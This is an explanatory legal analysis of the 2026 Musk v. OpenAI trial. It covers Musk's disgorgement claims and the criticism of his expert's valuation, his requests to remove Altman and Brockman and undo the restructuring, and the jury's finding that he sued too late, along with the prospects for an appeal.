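Eddy, arguing for OpenAI, ridiculed the idea that Musk's donations came with "strings" that lasted "forever". If the jurors agreed that he had attached no conditions, they had little reason to think it unjust for the nonprofit to keep his money. The argument was weaker for Brockman, because an unrestricted gift to a charity is not a gift to its president. OpenAI also needed to persuade the jurors that Brockman's stake was fair pay for building the company.

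## What Musk asked the court to order

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, and in January 2026 he asked for as much as $134 billion. In April he asked the judge to direct any money to OpenAI's nonprofit instead, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the 2025 restructuring. She never ruled on these requests, because she accepted the jury's finding that he had sued too late, as OPB reported.

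### Compensation, return and disgorgement

A court can measure a money award in several ways. Compensation makes up for the claimant's loss. Restitution, in its simplest form, returns what the claimant handed over. Disgorgement takes away the wrongdoer's gain, even if the claimant lost far less.

Suppose a trustee holds $100,000 for a school and secretly uses it to buy shares in his own name. The shares rise to $1 million, and he puts the $100,000 back. The school has lost very little, but a court can still make him hand over the other $900,000. Otherwise he would profit from breaking his duty, and other trustees might do the same.

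Compensation and the return of his gifts would both have produced small sums for Musk. Even with 10 per cent compound interest for ten years, his $38 million would grow only to about $100 million. His loss may have been smaller than that. Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant who testified for OpenAI, traced the donations and said they had all gone towards the nonprofit's mission, Local News Matters reported. OpenAI argued that Musk could recover no more than he gave, according to *Looking Past Valuation Headlines*, an analysis of the claim by the legal technology company Darrow. Only disgorgement could reach tens of billions, because it is based on OpenAI's current value.

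The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* limits disgorgement to the net profit "attributable to the underlying wrong". Musk therefore had to show how much of OpenAI's value came from misusing his gifts.

### Where the figures came from

On 16 January 2026, the day after the judge denied OpenAI summary judgment, Musk filed a notice of the remedies he wanted. He took its figures from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist he had hired as an expert witness. *The Trial of the Century* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives the amounts.

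| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| From Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |
| Total as a multiple of Musk's gifts | About 2,100 | About 3,500 |

Most figures in the press are versions of this range. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026) rounded it to between $79 billion and $134 billion. Compass Lexecon (2026), a consulting firm that worked with defence experts, put the top at $135 billion. Reports of $109 billion refer only to OpenAI's part.

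The $150 billion figure is harder to trace. TechCentral.ie's *Elon Musk demands Sam Altman's resignation in escalating legal battle with OpenAI* (2026) reported "more than $150bn" on 9 April, and Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, used the same number after the verdict. Neither Musk's April filing nor OpenAI's response to it contains that figure. OpenAI's rising value may explain it, since Wazzan's method multiplies the company's value, but his highest January estimate was $134.5 billion.

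Musk also asked in January for punitive damages, without naming an amount. On 16 March, the judge wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that Musk was unlikely to get them.

### Wazzan's method

Wazzan multiplied the current value of OpenAI's for-profit company by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk. He put that portion at 50 to 75 per cent.

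The low estimate, $65.5 billion, equals half the value of the nonprofit's stake at the time. OpenAI was worth roughly $500 billion, according to PYMNTS, and the nonprofit owned 26.2 per cent of it, or $131 billion. The high estimate, $109.4 billion, is three quarters of about $146 billion, so he must have valued the stake at that amount.

Musk's portion is much harder to check. Wazzan based it on four factors, which Gonzalez Rogers listed in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026): Musk's share of the donations before he left in 2018, the stake he would have had under the founders' 2017 draft for a for-profit company, his current stake in xAI, and his non-cash contributions.

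For Microsoft, Wazzan started with its gains from investing in OpenAI and applied the same percentages, 26.2% for the nonprofit's share and 50% to 75% for Musk's contribution. His results imply that Microsoft had gained about $102 billion to $128 billion.

In the notice, Musk's lawyers compared him to an early investor in a startup, who "may realize gains many orders of magnitude greater" than the original investment. This explains the size of the claim but fits badly with the rest of his case. An investor buys a share of future profits, but Musk said he had made charitable gifts. In their joint brief, *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft accused him of trying to turn donations into "a $100 billion-plus equity stake".

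That description was fair, because Wazzan agreed at his deposition that some of the nonprofit's "economic interests would transfer to Musk" if the court adopted his analysis. By Wazzan's percentages, Musk would have received the equivalent of 13 to 20 per cent of OpenAI, which competes with his own company, from the charity he said he was protecting.

### The defendants' criticisms

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to exclude most of Wazzan's conclusions. An expert in federal court must use a reliable method, and they argued that nobody could test Wazzan's because he never said how much weight he gave each factor. At his deposition, a lawyer asked him what part of the 50 to 75 per cent came from Musk's donations. "All of it," he said. Asked whether that meant none of it came from the non-cash contributions, he replied, "All of it is attributed to all of it." He also acknowledged that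 one would not find the last step of his method in a textbook.

The defendants accused him of choosing factors that favoured Musk. He had cited Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, in xAI. The 2017 draft was for a company the founders never created, and its percentages assumed that Musk would invest $100 million. Musk's lawyers answered that the draft came from Brockman and Sutskever and so reflected how they valued Musk's contribution. But if they offered him a large stake because he was going to invest $100 million, the draft is poor evidence of what his earlier gifts were worth.

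Wazzan also treated money given before Musk left the board as more valuable than later donations. This makes some sense, because early money is scarce and a new organisation may fail without it. But he cited no study to support the distinction, which had a large effect on his estimate. Musk gave a little under 30 per cent of all donations through 2020. If Wazzan had set Musk's portion at 30 per cent, his low estimate for OpenAI would have fallen from $65.5 billion to about $39 billion.

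Perhaps the most damaging criticism of Wazzan was that he had not measured what anyone other than Musk contributed. He had no figures for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, other donors or the staff, and said their contributions "would reside in the piece that's left over". He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma but did not know who Kingma was. Musk's lawyers replied that Wazzan had accounted for the employees when he valued their separate stake in the for-profit. This answers only part of the objection, because employees had also added to the nonprofit's value before the for-profit existed.

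Microsoft also objected that Wazzan had not examined how its conduct led to its gains. The defendants saw no reason why the nonprofit's 26.2 per cent share should determine how much of Microsoft's profit was wrongful. They also argued that his figure for OpenAI already included every gain he could attribute to Musk, so adding a separate sum from Microsoft counted some of it twice.

### The ruling on the expert

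Gonzalez Rogers was sceptical of Wazzan's numbers at a hearing on 13 March. She said a jury would understand that he was "pulling these numbers out of the air", according to Drew, a reporter for The Information. She asked herself whether she found his work convincing and answered, "Not really." Local News Matters reported that she was also concerned about his qualifications, but seemed satisfied when she heard that he had funded startups as a venture capitalist.

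The judge said that if she excluded Wazzan, "this trial is done", because Musk had no other evidence of damages, according to PYMNTS's *Musk's $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge*. This was true of the claim for money, but even without Wazzan, Musk could have asked for an injunction on his charitable trust claim.

On 25 March the judge ruled that Wazzan could testify. She wrote that the issue was whether his method was reliable, not whether she agreed with him. He had explained why each factor mattered, and she gave him some latitude because startups are hard to value and the facts were unusual. She left it to the jury to consider whether he had picked convenient factors when deciding how much to believe him. He could also assume that the defendants had done wrong, since other witnesses would have to prove it.

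The judge rejected the complaint that the expert had not compared Musk with other contributors, citing a few paragraphs of his report. She did not discuss his deposition answers, which suggest that he did little comparison, if any.

She was firmer about Microsoft, reasoning that Wazzan did not have to isolate the effect of Microsoft's own acts because someone who aids a breach can be liable for the main wrongdoer's breach. Jurors could decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had caused harm. She left the question of double counting until after the trial but added that Musk "cannot double recover".

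### The change of April 2026

On 7 April, less than three weeks before jury selection, Musk changed the remedies he sought. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he said he would not seek any remedy "directed to benefiting himself personally" and asked for all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to go to "the OpenAI charity".

This suited a charitable trust claim much better. When a trustee diverts charitable trust property, a court normally restores it to its public purpose. Paying the donor instead would deprive the public of it again. Musk's January request had an especially severe form of this problem, because Wazzan testified that all of the OpenAI gains he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit. Musk was therefore asking the charity to pay him because others had allegedly enriched themselves from it.

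But the change also undermined his figures. The nonprofit cannot give up its gains to itself, so the $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion Wazzan calculated for OpenAI no longer made sense as an award. Only the $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft could easily go to the nonprofit. The rest would have to come from Altman, Brockman, other investors or the for-profit companies, and Wazzan admitted that he had not analysed wrongful profits for any OpenAI defendant except the nonprofit. Fortune (2026) nevertheless reported on the eve of trial that Musk wanted up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm. Wazzan's report did not support that amount for the nonprofit, though the award could still have been very large, since Brockman's stake alone was worth almost $30 billion.

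OpenAI (2026) called the new request a "legal ambush" in its response of 10 April. It said the parties had spent weeks preparing jury instructions and witness lists for a trial about one remedy. At the March hearing, Musk's lawyer had answered "Correct, Your Honor" when the judge asked whether Musk wanted the same remedy on all four claims.

OpenAI had good reason to complain, though Musk had written in January that he planned to seek an injunction after the trial if he won. By OpenAI's account, its lawyers then asked for details and he refused to give them. He had not mentioned removing anyone, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI opposes Elon Musk's "amended" notice of remedies* (2026) confirms that he had not said the money would go to the nonprofit.

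OpenAI also argued that Musk was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had barred him from doing in May 2025. This objection is stronger against his unjust enrichment claim than against the trust claim. A settlor enforces a trust in his own name but asks for the property to be returned to the trust's purpose. If the judge was right that Musk could sue as the settlor, it would be odd to deny him the remedy that settlors usually want.

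### Removing Altman and Brockman

Musk asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and to remove both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit company. He also wanted them to hand over to the charity all the shares and other financial benefits they had gained from the for-profit business.

Musk cited two California cases in which charities had lost their directors, one after a jury verdict and the other through a settlement. OpenAI pointed out that the state's Attorney General had brought both. It also relied on section 5223 of the Corporations Code, which lets only a director, a minimum number of members or the Attorney General ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director, and Musk was none of these.

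This seemed a strong answer to the request about the board. But OpenAI had argued earlier that another section of the same code did not apply to it because it was a Delaware corporation, so it could not easily rely on the code's limits now. Section 5223 is also about directors, so it did not clearly prevent the judge from removing Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit.

### Undoing the restructuring

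Musk asked the court to unwind the for-profit conversion so that OpenAI would again operate as "a bona fide public charity", and he called this his most fundamental request. He relied on merger cases in which courts had made companies undo a deal. In one, *Steves & Sons v. JELD-WEN*, the claimant had sued four years after the merger closed.

OpenAI answered that Musk had waited too long to ask. He knew in September 2025 that the restructuring was coming, but he neither tried to block it nor amended his complaint after it closed in October. His own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that his concern was "not this transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. OpenAI added that investors and business partners had since made plans around the new structure, and that the Attorneys General of California and Delaware had approved it after long negotiations.

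*JELD-WEN* shows that a court can undo a deal despite a delay of a few months. But it was an antitrust case, in which the merger itself was the wrong. Schizer's testimony made it harder to argue that the 2025 restructuring was itself the wrong in Musk's case.

Musk also left it unclear how much the judge should undo. Reversing only the October 2025 transaction would have restored the capped-profit structure, including Microsoft's 2023 deal, which he regarded as a breach. Making OpenAI operate purely as a nonprofit would have required undoing the 2019 and 2021 investments too, although he told the jury that those had not broken the trust.

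Musk also asked for a permanent injunction requiring OpenAI to follow its original commitments to safety and open research. The court would have supervised any product release, fundraising round or corporate transaction that affected those commitments, and could have held OpenAI in contempt for breaking them. OpenAI objected that a federal judge would have to manage its business indefinitely. The objection is persuasive, because reasonable people disagree about whether releasing a powerful model openly is the safe choice, and a judge would have had to settle such arguments every time OpenAI launched a product.

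### A decision for the judge

American juries traditionally decide claims for damages, while judges decide equitable remedies, such as injunctions and orders removing a trustee. Disgorgement can be either a legal or an equitable remedy. Before April, Musk argued that his claim was legal because he wanted money for a benefit the defendants had received from him. He had little basis for that argument once he wanted the money to go to the charity, and his other requests were plainly equitable.

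In March the judge had already said that any damages figure from the jury would probably be only advisory, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial*. She then proposed dividing the trial so that jurors would not consider remedies, and all three sides agreed on 16 April (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*).

The division also eased one of OpenAI's complaints. In March the judge had barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling jurors what the Attorneys General decided about the restructuring, partly because Musk could not cross-examine the officials. OpenAI said it needed that evidence if Musk was going to ask her to undo the restructuring. With no jury at the remedies stage, she would have had more freedom to consider the evidence.

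On 13 May the judge had still not decided which non-monetary remedies Musk could pursue, Local News Matters reported. The remedies hearing opened five days later without the jurors present, according to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday*. The hearing ended early when the jury returned its verdict.

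## Why the claims failed: the deadline, the verdict and the appeal

The verdict that cut short the remedies hearing on 18 May 2026 addressed only whether Musk had sued in time. A claim filed after the legal deadline fails even if it has merit. The jurors had to decide when Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue.

### The deadlines and the discovery rule

The time limit on a claim normally starts running once everything the claimant needs to prove has happened. But if a trustee secretly sells a school's land and the school finds out ten years later, a three-year limit counted from the sale would already have ended. The discovery rule avoids this by starting the time limit only when the claimant discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. In her January 2026 order, available on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers took both rules from *Aryeh v. Canon*, a 2013 California Supreme Court decision.

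A claimant "has reason to discover" a wrong when warning signs would lead a sensible person to look into it. The time limit then starts to run, even if he ignores them. OpenAI could therefore win by showing that Musk had enough information to find out, without proving what he was thinking in 2019 or 2020.

The judge told the jurors to allow three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, Local News Matters reported. Musk filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. If he knew or should have known before the cut-off that he had a claim, he had sued too late. He did not add Microsoft until 14 November 2024, so the cut-off for the claim against it, which had a three-year limit, was 14 November 2021. The Ringer (2026) mistakenly swaps the two-year and three-year deadlines,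 and MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) wrongly gives August 2021 for both claims against OpenAI.

The two-year period is California's deadline for suing over an obligation not based on a written document. The implied contract claim Musk dropped in October 2025 would probably have had the same deadline, so dropping it did not leave him with less time to sue.

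The court counted back from the federal suit, not from the state suit that Musk had filed on 29 February 2024 and then withdrawn. Counting from the state suit would have moved the cut-off for the trust claim back five months, to the end of February 2021. That would probably not have changed the outcome, because nearly everything OpenAI relied on had happened before then. The main event between the two cut-offs was Microsoft's $2 billion investment in March 2021, and Musk told the jury he had no objection to it.

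### What Musk knew and when

Five of the six main events in the argument about timing happened before both cut-off dates.

| Date | Event | Distance from 5 August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk began to suspect that he was "being swindled" | About four years before |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP | Almost three years before |
| 6–11 March 2019 | Altman sent him the draft announcement, and Musk asked him to make clear that he had no financial interest | Almost two and a half years before |
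| July 2019 | Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment | About two years before |
| September 2020 | Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" | More than ten months before |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion | About 17 months after |

The earliest event, Musk's suspicion in 2017, was the least useful to OpenAI. He said in his deposition that he began to suspect that year that the others' "real goal was to create a closed-source maximum-profit entity". But OpenAI had no for-profit arm in 2017, so there was not yet a breach for him to discover. His suspicion mattered more to the fraud claim, in which the alleged wrong was the false promise itself, but he dropped that claim before trial. The suspicion still hurt his case because it gave him good reason to watch what OpenAI did next.

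The draft terms of August 2018 had a similar weakness as evidence, since they described a plan that OpenAI had not yet carried out. But they showed Musk what was planned, and he did not reply. In 2015 he had told Altman that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", according to trial evidence reported by Law360. Someone with that worry could be expected to read the terms of a new for-profit company. Musk also had a source in Zilis, who asked him in 2018 whether she should "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing", The Ringer reported.

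On 6 March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement of OpenAI's for-profit company, and again Musk did not answer. Five days later, when the press reported the news, Musk wrote to Altman asking him to make clear that Musk had no financial stake in the new company. He must therefore have known that OpenAI had a for-profit arm. If his gifts had required OpenAI to remain purely a nonprofit, he knew that day that it had broken the condition.

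Musk told the jury that he had never objected to a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled. That made the March 2019 email much less damaging, but it also meant he had to show a different, later breach.

His post of September 2020 was harder to explain. OpenAI had just licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, and Musk wrote that this "does seem like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He was already making both complaints he later took to court, that OpenAI had closed its technology and that it was serving a company. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen "returned again and again" to the post during the trial, according to Local News Matters. Three years from the post ended in September 2023, more than ten months before Musk sued OpenAI and more than a year before he sued Microsoft.

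Musk's post is hard to dismiss as a passing remark, because he stopped paying OpenAI's rent that month over the same complaint. He also testified that the licence was the reason he no longer trusted Altman. The post alone might not prove that he thought he had a legal claim, since people exaggerate on social media.

That left the $10 billion deal of January 2023. If Musk had no reason to suspect a breach until then, both of his claims against OpenAI were in time. Law360 reported that he said he realised in late 2022, which would also have been recent enough.

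### Gradual change and later breaches

Musk responded that OpenAI had changed gradually and hidden how far it had gone. At trial he described three phases of growing suspicion, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer's reporter thought that he made this argument lazily and that it did not hold the jurors' attention.

Some evidence supported the argument. Altman told Musk in a March 2019 message that investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had also told him how high the cap on investors' profits was, or had told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all of the nonprofit's intellectual property to the new company. Musk called the public disclosures "bare bones". A donor can know that a charity owns a business without knowing that the business now has the charity's staff and research.

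But the discovery rule also covers what Musk could have found out. He was a former co-chair who could write to Altman directly, and Altman had twice sent him documents about the new company without getting a reply. The time limit usually starts to run once a claimant knows enough to realise that there may have been a wrong, even if he doesn't yet know how bad it is.

Musk's account of the breach also undercut his complaint about secrecy. The most important hidden fact was the 2019 transfer of assets. If that was the breach, he could argue that OpenAI had concealed it, but he told the jury that the 2019 and 2021 deals with Microsoft were not a problem and that the breach came in 2023. On that account, he would not have sued over what OpenAI concealed about 2019. A lawyer may argue both positions as alternatives, but doing so may make jurors doubt both.

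Musk could also have dealt with the early dates by treating the 2023 deal as a fresh breach with its own deadline. His side came close to this. Daily Journal reported his argument that the breach "wasn't complete", or that he was at least unaware of it, until the 2023 investment. Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument. This presents the breach as one long process that ended in 2023, which is not quite the same as saying that OpenAI committed a separate wrong that year.

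California law leaves some room for the stronger version. In *Aryeh*, the case Gonzalez Rogers cited on the discovery rule, the plaintiff said Canon had repeatedly overcharged him for copies on machines he leased. He had noticed years before he sued, but the court let him pursue claims over the more recent charges because each one could start a new limitations period.

It isn't clear that this would have worked for Musk. A series of similar bills is easy to divide up, whereas OpenAI could say that the 2023 deal only extended an arrangement it had announced in 2019. Musk could also point to other late events. His lawyers told the jury about the stakes OpenAI had given insiders, including one for Sutskever now worth $7 billion, and about its deals with companies in which Altman had invested, such as Helion Energy and Cerebras. But Musk would have had to show that each of these misused property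 that OpenAI held on his terms, years after it had spent his donations. He also could have recovered only what OpenAI gained from the later events.

According to Local News Matters, the jury was instructed that Musk's whole claim was too late if, at any time before the cut-off, he knew or should have known that he had a claim. Jurors who thought he could have sued in 2020 therefore did not need to consider what was different about 2023.

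The defendants argued that Musk had never had any claims and also that he had known about them for years. These arguments were awkward to make together but compatible, because a defendant can deny doing anything wrong and add that, if he did, the claimant knew about it at the time.

### From January to May

Gonzalez Rogers had most of these documents in January 2026, when she refused to decide the timing question herself. She was answering a different question from the one the jury later decided, so the verdict did not correct her ruling.

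To win on the deadline at summary judgment, OpenAI had to show that no reasonable juror could accept Musk's account. The judge cited a 1982 appeals court ruling under which anyone seeking to win on this issue without a trial has "an extremely difficult burden", because whoever decides the facts must determine what a person had reason to know. OpenAI argued that the unjust enrichment claim had expired whichever deadline applied, since Musk made his last payment in September 2020. The judge answered that he might not have had reason to discover the wrong until 2023.

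The judge did not rule on the deadline for the charitable trust claim. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) challenged that claim only by arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust. It raised the deadline against his other claims. The judge discussed a three-year period for the fraud claim, which Musk later dropped, though the evidence about what he knew was largely the same for both claims.

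In May Musk was no longer entitled to the benefit of the doubt. The jurors had seen him testify for three days and could decide whether they believed him. Savitt told them that witnesses had said between 150 and 200 times that they could not recall or remember something, "nearly all" of them on Musk's side. That was an advocate's count, but it was a problem for Musk because his case depended on his memory of when he had realised what was going on.

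Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows which event persuaded them. For the trust claim, any event before August 2021 was enough. The March 2019 email and the September 2020 post are the most likely, because they are in Musk's own words and needed no witness to interpret them. On this evidence, the finding was reasonable and probably the better reading of the facts.

### What the jury answered

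The jury of six women and three men reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. They were quick partly because the verdict form, which both sides had agreed to, put the deadline first. According to Chakraborty, they answered yes to Question 1, on whether the trust claim was too late, and yes to Question 3, which asked the same about unjust enrichment. The form's instructions were then to skip everything else.

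They therefore made no finding about OpenAI's conduct, although Law360 reported that the jury had "cleared" it of breaching a trust.

They also skipped two of OpenAI's defences. One was laches, which applies when a claimant has waited unreasonably long and the delay has harmed the defendant. Laches has no fixed time limit, so OpenAI might have won on it even if Musk had met both deadlines.

The other defence was unclean hands, which OpenAI based on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business, according to Law360. That is a more serious accusation than wanting control, especially if he was recruiting while he was still OpenAI's co-chair. But OpenAI would still have had to connect the recruiting to his claims, and it seems to have little to do with the terms of his donations.

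Piedmont Exedra explained that the jurors did not consider Musk's claim against Microsoft, which failed because it depended on the trust claim. Daily Journal reported that Microsoft also won on the statute of limitations, but that the jurors never reached the question about the separate cut-off date for Microsoft.

This reasoning has a gap, because OpenAI could in theory have breached a trust with Microsoft's help even though Musk sued OpenAI too late. But the gap probably made no difference to the result. Microsoft's cut-off was three months later than OpenAI's, so if Musk should have known about the breach before August 2021, he should also have known about it before November. His September 2020 post shows that he knew about Microsoft's role too.

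Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims in court. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). She added that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding, which was why she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". She told the lawyers she would issue a brief written ruling later.

### The "calendar technicality"

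Musk responded that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits, "just on a calendar technicality". He added that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits, but that also meant the alleged theft was still in question. The jury had been considering the question of timing that he raised.

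Musk called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had "used the jury as a fig leaf" in a post that he later deleted, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Her record in the case makes this hard to believe, since she had arranged an early trial for his claims and twice refused to throw them out over the deadline. Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft had all agreed to an advisory jury in April, according to Berg.

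Savitt rejected the word "technical" and told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one", because it meant Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor. He also said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts", which overstated the verdict. The jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not say why he had waited, nor did they reject his account of what the founders promised in 2015.

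In his closing argument, Savitt told the jurors that filing deadlines protect defendants from "opportunistic lawsuits" and exist because "evidence gets lost" and people forget what happened.

The point about evidence has limited force in this case. Many witnesses in 2026 could not remember conversations from 2015 and 2017, but the most important evidence survived in emails and in Brockman's journal. If Musk had sued in September 2023, three years after his post, the witnesses' memories would have been less than a year fresher at trial.

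The stronger reason for a deadline is fairness to people who have acted in the meantime. In 2019 or 2020 a court could have told OpenAI to change its structure with fairly little disruption. By August 2024 Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and employees had built careers and fortunes on the arrangement. A donor who can wait that long can see whether the business succeeds before deciding whether to object. Musk may not have been waiting for that reason, but his behaviour before the trial did not help his image as a disinterested donor. The Ringer reported that he contacted OpenAI's founders two days before it began to suggest a settlement. When Brockman turned him down, he replied that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America".

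A serious objection is that a charitable trust exists for the public, and the public did not receive Altman's term sheet or write Musk's posts. It seems odd for the public's interest to depend on what one donor knew and when. The best answer is that the Attorneys General represent the public, and the jury decided only what Musk knew.

James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, called the ending anticlimactic. "The whole thing ended on a calendar," he told Piedmont Exedra. He also thought the case had harmed OpenAI even though it won, because three weeks of damaging evidence about how it is run is now permanently public.

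### What an appeal could argue

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. To succeed he would need to find a mistake of law, because appeals courts rarely disturb findings of fact. Appeals judges work from transcripts and exhibits and have not watched anyone testify, so they leave a finding alone if the evidence can reasonably support it, even if they would have decided differently. They give no such deference on questions of law. When Musk should have known about a breach is mainly a question of fact, and The Ringer judged his chances of overturning the finding against him to be low.

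The advisory jury complicates the appeal because its answers did not bind the judge, and federal procedure requires her to state her own findings. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a Northwestern University law professor who studies juries, as saying that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The Ninth Circuit would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, though she can point to nine jurors who heard the same evidence and agreed with her.

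This makes her written ruling important. If it said only that she accepted the verdict, Musk could complain that she had not explained what he knew and when. The likely remedy would be an order to explain more fully, which would gain him time without changing the result.

Musk's best legal argument is probably that the 2023 deal was a fresh breach, which the jurors should have considered separately, whatever he had known in 2020. The appeals court would decide for itself whether California law allows that approach to a charitable trust. But his lawyers agreed to the verdict form, and a party usually cannot complain on appeal about something it accepted at trial. He would have the same problem if he argued that a late claim against OpenAI should not have ended the claim against Microsoft.

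Musk's other possible grounds for appeal look weaker. His own lawyers conceded the point that set a two-year deadline for the unjust enrichment claim. The evidence about human extinction that the judge kept from the jury had no bearing on when he should have sued. He also won on standing before trial, but an appeal would reopen that question and he could lose.

Even a successful appeal would not establish that OpenAI had done wrong. A judge or jury would still have to answer the six questions the jurors skipped. That might require another trial. But Gonzalez Rogers heard all the evidence on liability, and because the jury was only advisory, she could perhaps decide those questions herself.

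A party normally cannot appeal until the trial judge has resolved every claim in the case, and much of this case was still undecided. The judge can allow an earlier appeal by entering a final judgment on some claims if there is no good reason for delay. Molo had a reasonable argument for the early appeal he wanted, because the remaining claims are mostly about competition and depend on different facts. As of late May 2026, Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal.

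### The claims that remained

The verdict did not resolve the claims in phase two. In January, Gonzalez Rogers listed nine claims that Musk's side still had in that phase. Four are under federal antitrust law, three are under California's competition statutes, and the others allege unfair competition and false advertising. The jury's finding about what Musk knew of a breach of trust does not settle whether these claims were filed too late, because they concern different wrongs.

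Gonzalez Rogers dismissed both racketeering claims for good in August 2025, in an order covered by Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). In the same order she refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, which accuse Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with the company's business prospects. OpenAI alleges that he tried to make it harder for the company to raise money through misleading attacks in the media and his February 2025 offer for its assets, which it calls a sham.

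After the verdict, Savitt described the lawsuit as a weapon used against a competitor, which is close to what OpenAI alleges in those counterclaims. But the verdict does not prove the counterclaims. Musk could have sued too late and still believed his complaint, and he could have made a hostile offer that he was willing to pay for.
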